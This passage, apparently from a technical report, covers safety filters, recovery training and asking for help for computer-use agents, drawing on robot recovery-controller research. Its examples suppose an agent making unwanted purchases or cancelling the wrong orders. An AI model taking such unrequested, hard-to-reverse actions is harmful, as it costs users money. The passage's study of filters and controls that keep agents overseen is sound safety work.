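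Keeping the filter also lets the agent learn to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with the filter they will have when deployed, so they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. An agent trained without its filter may keep proposing the same blocked action and make no progress.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise in which a filter screens the agent's actions during training, but the agent also receives a safety score so that it learns to propose safe actions itself. For a computer-use agent, that would mean keeping the filter permanently, explaining each block, and giving the agent a modest penalty for each block that a reviewer confirms. None of these studies has tested that combination on a computer-use agent.

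The developer can measure how much the agent still depends on the filter by testing it with the filter off. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and had the agent play 1,000 games without a shield. A computer-use agent could take the same kind of test in a mock shop, where a program counts every attempted payment and no real purchases are made.

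## How an agent can learn recovery when risky states are closed off

A filter that works well also takes away some of the agent's practice at recovery. An agent that learns by trial and error learns only about the situations it reaches, so it learns to repair a mistake only if some rollouts continue after that mistake, and none do when the filter blocks it.

In N rollouts, the average number that continue past a particular mistake is

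$$n = N\,q\,m$$

where q is the share of rollouts in which the agent proposes the mistake, and m is the share of those proposals that the filter misses. Suppose the agent proposes an unwanted payment in 1 rollout out of 200. vivo's training rounds have 64 rollouts each, so without a filter the agent would see the aftermath about once every three rounds. If the filter missed 3.4 percent of these payments, that would happen about once every 92 rounds. Even then, GRPO would compare that rollout with seven others in which probably nothing had gone wrong. A good repair could score below average, and training would discourage it.

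The agent still needs to know how to recover, because the filter will miss some mistakes after release too. It may already have part of this skill, since language models are trained on plenty of text about refunds, and going back from one wrong page is much like going back from another. But it is unclear how much this helps on a refund page the agent has never used.

### Which mistakes need practice

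In the headphones example, the agent can leave a wrong page by pressing Back, so blocking that mistake would take away useful practice without preventing any harm.

If the agent also cancels the kettle order, the repair is harder because the agent has to buy the kettle again. A filter that blocks payments also blocks this repair, as does removing the payment card. The agent should stop before it cancels a third order, tell the user what it has done, and ask whether to reorder at today's price.

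If the agent buys a second pair of headphones, pressing Back does not reverse the payment. The useful skills are stopping, reporting the purchase and finding out whether the shop accepts a cancellation or return. The agent should also ask the user before requesting a return, since that commits them to something new.

Blocking the purchase doesn't deprive the agent of practice at undoing it, because the agent couldn't have undone it. The agent does lose practice at reporting the purchase and compensating for it, but a developer can teach those skills with recordings or in a mock shop, since they don't require a real purchase.

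### Correcting a failed run afterwards

vivo tries to extract some of this teaching from runs that have already failed. If the agent got everything right until step N, a stronger model looks at the screenshot, the goal and the history, and writes the action that the agent should have taken. A person takes over when the stronger model is unsure or the account is in a complicated state. The agent then imitates the correct steps and the rewritten one.

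Nobody can test the rewritten action, because vivo can't return the phone and account to their earlier state. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* acknowledges that this method supplies only a single corrected step. A full sequence of error, diagnosis and repair has to come from new rollouts on devices.

vivo nevertheless describes the corrected step as a lesson in what to do after going off track. That seems too generous. If all the earlier steps were right, the agent sees the screen at step N before it makes its mistake. The correction teaches it to press Cancel beside the headphones instead of the kettle. It doesn't teach the agent what to do once the kettle order is gone.

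When a task asks for more than the agent can do, vivo keeps the correct beginning of the attempt and rewrites the instruction to match it. This produces a successful example of a shorter task but cuts out the failure the agent might have learned from. For interruptions such as pop-ups, vivo can add invented steps that close the pop-up and resume the task. Those steps teach a kind of recovery, but from something the phone did rather than from the agent's own mistake.

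When the agent keeps making the same error, such as pressing Cancel in a system dialog, a model writes new tasks that target that error. The agent attempts these tasks in live rollouts, where it could make the error and then repair it. But vivo drops a task from reinforcement learning when every attempt fails. If the filter ended all eight attempts and vivo counted them as failures, the agent would stop training on the task it most needed to practise.

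vivo credits live practice with teaching its agent error recovery. Its experiment measured only how many tasks the agent completed, so the contribution of recovery to the improvement is unknown.

### A teacher that takes over

Xiaomi produces complete repairs by letting a stronger model step in during the run. At each step, this teacher model receives the screenshot, the history, the goal and the agent's action, then scores the action and explains the score. If the score stays below a threshold for several consecutive steps, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, gets back to a workable route and returns control to the agent. The recording then contains the agent's errors, an explanation of them and the steps that recovered from them. The agent learns from this recording by imitation.

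The takeover starts from the agent's own mistakes, which is its main advantage over recordings of people doing everything right. As the agent stops making the easy mistakes, the demonstrations cover harder ones.

Xiaomi also teaches recovery in ways that take fewer resources. It starts some examples on an unrelated page of the right app, so the agent has to find its way back without anyone first making a mistake. When a recording contains the same useless tap several times, Xiaomi keeps the taps in the history but trains the agent to imitate only the later step that gets it unstuck, such as pressing Back.

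The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* doesn't measure the effect of takeovers or compare its agent with one trained without them. Its only evidence of recovery is one illustrated case in which the agent notices an unexpected screen and changes its plan. The benchmark tasks on noticing impossible requests don't test whether the agent can correct its own errors.

Waiting for several low scores before stepping in is reasonable when an agent is wandering through menus, but too slow when a single tap can make a purchase. On a real account, the teacher would need a separate filter to block such actions, which would leave no purchase to recover from.

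### Returning to a saved state

If the trainer can restore an earlier state, the agent can make a mistake and try again. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, built this into two simple learning methods that store a value for every combination of state and action. Their program estimates how reversible each action is by checking whether the agent gets back to the earlier state within K steps:

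$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

Here y is 1 if the agent returns in time and 0 if not, and α controls how quickly the estimate changes. The agent loses reward in proportion to 1 − Φ, which makes actions it rarely returns from less attractive. If an action also turns out much worse than expected, the program puts the agent back where it was and lowers that action's value.

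In a small grid world with a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent and raised the average score by 55 percent. In a taxi simulation, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9 percent. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the rollback.

The program decides whether to undo each action only after observing its result. This does no harm in a grid world, but in a shop the payment would already have gone through. The reversibility estimate could also be wrong on a real account. After buying the headphones, the agent can return to exactly the same product page, so a program that compared only screens would classify the purchase as reversible.

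Rollback doesn't teach the agent to repair mistakes, because the program undoes them and the agent just gets another chance at the original decision. To teach repair, a developer could instead start the agent from a state saved just after the mistake. In a mock shop, for example, every rollout could begin with a kettle order already cancelled by mistake.

### Asking for help

When the developer can't restore the state, the agent can ask someone before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one. Without further information, no learning method can be sure of choosing well, so the agent needs a mentor who can show it what to do.

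Their main theorem concerns an agent that acts for T steps without any resets. Its regret is the total reward that the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus what the agent earns. Some algorithm keeps both the regret and the number of requests for help within

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\right)$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and the symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so as T grows, both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero. The agent ends up performing about as well as the mentor, who need not be perfect, and eventually hardly ever asks.

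The theorem depends on several assumptions. The most important is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar state:

$$\lVert P(s,\pi^m(s)) - P(s,\pi^m(s')) \rVert_{TV} \le L\,\lVert s-s' \rVert$$

Here πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and P gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The left side measures how much those probabilities change if the agent instead uses the mentor's action from another state, s′. The change can be at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent must also see the whole state and measure exactly how far it is from the states where the mentor has helped. Finally, it must know a set of possible behaviours that includes the mentor's and isn't too complex.

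The proof begins with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and makes few errors if it receives the correct action at every step. Plaut and colleagues provide the correct action on only a random share of steps and calculate how many more errors the learner makes.

The agent also follows a rule for unfamiliar states. Before acting, it looks for the nearest state in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is about to take. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor for help. If it is closer, even a wrong prediction adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of errors. ε shrinks as the run gets longer, fast enough that this total goes to zero. The number of requests stays limited because a bounded space has room for only so many states at least ε apart.

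Finally, they divide the regret into a part from the agent reaching worse states than the mentor would and a part from it choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. They show that both parts stay small if a method's risk of catastrophe is low enough in every environment that meets the assumptions.

The guarantee is weak for anything as complicated as a screen. With only ten dimensions, the agent needs about four million times as many steps to halve the share of steps on which it might have to ask for help. The algorithm also needs an exact measure of unfamiliarity, which is hard to define for screens because two order pages may differ by one line of text but require different buttons. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

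The basic rule of asking for help on unfamiliar screens is still useful. A screen that follows a mistake is likely to be unfamiliar, so the agent will tend to ask when it needs to learn a repair, and the person's answer supplies the missing demonstration. The agent in PAINT, a 2022 method, instead learns to recognise states that it can't get out of and asks for someone to reset the environment. A reset lets the agent continue but doesn't show it a repair, and nobody can reset a sent message or a completed payment.

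### Recovery controllers for robots

Robots have a similar problem, because a fall can damage the machine. Two research teams each gave a learning robot a second controller that takes over when the robot is in danger. Both recovery controllers learned their job beforehand and didn't change while the robots practised their main tasks.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on three simulated walking robots. It defines a safe region around an upright posture. When the robot leaves this region, the recovery controller tries to bring it back, and then the learning agent continues. The safe region starts small and grows during training, so the agent gradually handles more by itself.

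This creates a problem for the update, since some of the actions in each run came from the recovery controller. The researchers' solution is to sum only over the steps that the agent chose:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,r(\tau)\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

𝓡 is the safe region, π gives the probabilities of the agent's actions, and r(τ) is the reward for the whole run, including the part under the recovery controller. The agent gets no credit or blame for actions it didn't choose, but their consequences still affect its reward. The robot earns no task reward during a rescue, so relying on rescues lowers its total reward. An agent that gets full reward after a silent block doesn't lose reward this way.

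The agent also imitates the recovery controller, but only in rescues that succeeded. This matters most when the controller is poor. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7 percent of rescues ended in a fall. Imitating the successful ones raised the final reward by 2,524 points, in a task where 2,250 points counted as success.

In tests by Daneshmand and colleagues, the three robots had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than with ordinary training without a recovery controller, and their final performance was equal or better. On Ant, the method succeeded in all ten training runs, while the five comparison methods never succeeded. Each robot needed a recovery controller that already worked, and every test was in simulation.

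A computer-use agent could use the same kind of update when a teacher takes over. However, the proof covers only takeovers that depend on the state, so it doesn't cover an action filter, which reacts to what the agent proposes. If the update left out a blocked proposal, the agent wouldn't learn from it that the proposal was bad.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard. Before each movement, a safety model estimates the risk of a future violation and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery controller acts instead.

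The recovery controller learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from a near failure. Shithil and Liu chose not to let it learn by trial and error because it acts when a wrong movement is most likely to break something.

| USB task, average of three runs | Unsafe events in three hours of training | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety model or recovery controller | 56 | 71% |
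| Recovery, with a standard safety model | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, ignoring uncertainty | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

The last three versions used the same recovery controller, so the improvement came from choosing better when to use it. Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous roughly halved the unsafe events, which gives some practical support to the rule that Plaut and colleagues analyse. In two simulated tasks, SEVI had 30 and 13 percent fewer unsafe events than the standard safety model. It still allowed 15 unsafe events in three hours on the real arm, which may be acceptable for a USB plug but would be far too many for payments.

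### Why an app has no equivalent of standing still

Both robots have a fallback that works from most dangerous positions. The walking robot can try to stand upright, and the arm can move away from the motherboard. The developers can measure how far each robot is from safety. Danger usually builds up over several steps.

Apps have no single recovery action that is always safe. Pressing Back safely leaves a checkout page, but it can't unsend a message, and in some apps it discards a half-written form. Stopping is often the best choice, as when a shopping cart is still unpaid. But if the agent has cancelled a train booking and not yet booked the replacement, stopping may leave the user without a seat.

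The closest match to a robot's near failure is a confirmation page that shows the wrong item. A developer could record people noticing the error there and going back, much as Shithil and Liu recorded rescues of the arm. A "Buy again" button that charges a stored card skips that page, so there is no intermediate state in which a recovery controller could act.

### A proposed arrangement

The following is a proposal. It combines parts of the methods above, and none of these studies tested the combination on a computer-use agent.

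The agent would first practise recovery in mock apps, starting from errors that the developer makes on purpose. The best source of errors is the violation log, because it records what this agent gets wrong. If the filter blocked a click on Cancel beside the kettle, the developer would recreate that screen in the mock shop, carry out the click and save the resulting state. Eight rollouts would then start from that state, so GRPO would compare different repairs of the same mistake. The developer would exclude the planted click from the update, because training on it might teach the agent to make it.

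When the agent can undo a mistake, a program would check that the stored data are correct again and that nothing else has changed. When it can't, the agent would earn the full score by stopping, naming the affected order and amount, and asking before it tried to compensate. During ordinary tasks, the agent would still lose part of the score for a mistake it made and then repaired.

On the real account, the filter would allow only mistakes that the agent can undo exactly. These correspond to the two lowest of Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes. The account would have no means of payment.

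| Mistake | In the mock app | On the real account |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong page | Practise finding the way back | Allow |
| Putting the wrong item in the cart | Practise removing it | Allow |
| Cancelling a second order | Practise stopping, reporting and reordering with permission | Block |
| Buying a second pair of headphones | Practise reporting and asking about a return | Impossible without a means of payment |
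| Messaging the wrong person | Practise reporting and offering a correction | Block |

Practice on the real account would expose the agent to problems that mock apps tend to lack, such as a login that expires halfway through a repair. Tencent's PhoneBuddy already split its rollouts between real and mock apps, so such a split is practical. When the filter blocked an action, the agent would receive the reason and either choose another action or ask a person. The person's answer could become a new demonstration.

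This would take more work than using existing mock apps, because the developer might have to add missing pages for returns and complaints. A mock shop also responds to a return request as programmed, while a real seller may refuse or take a week to reply. The agent should therefore learn to tell the user that it has requested a refund, not that the money is coming back.
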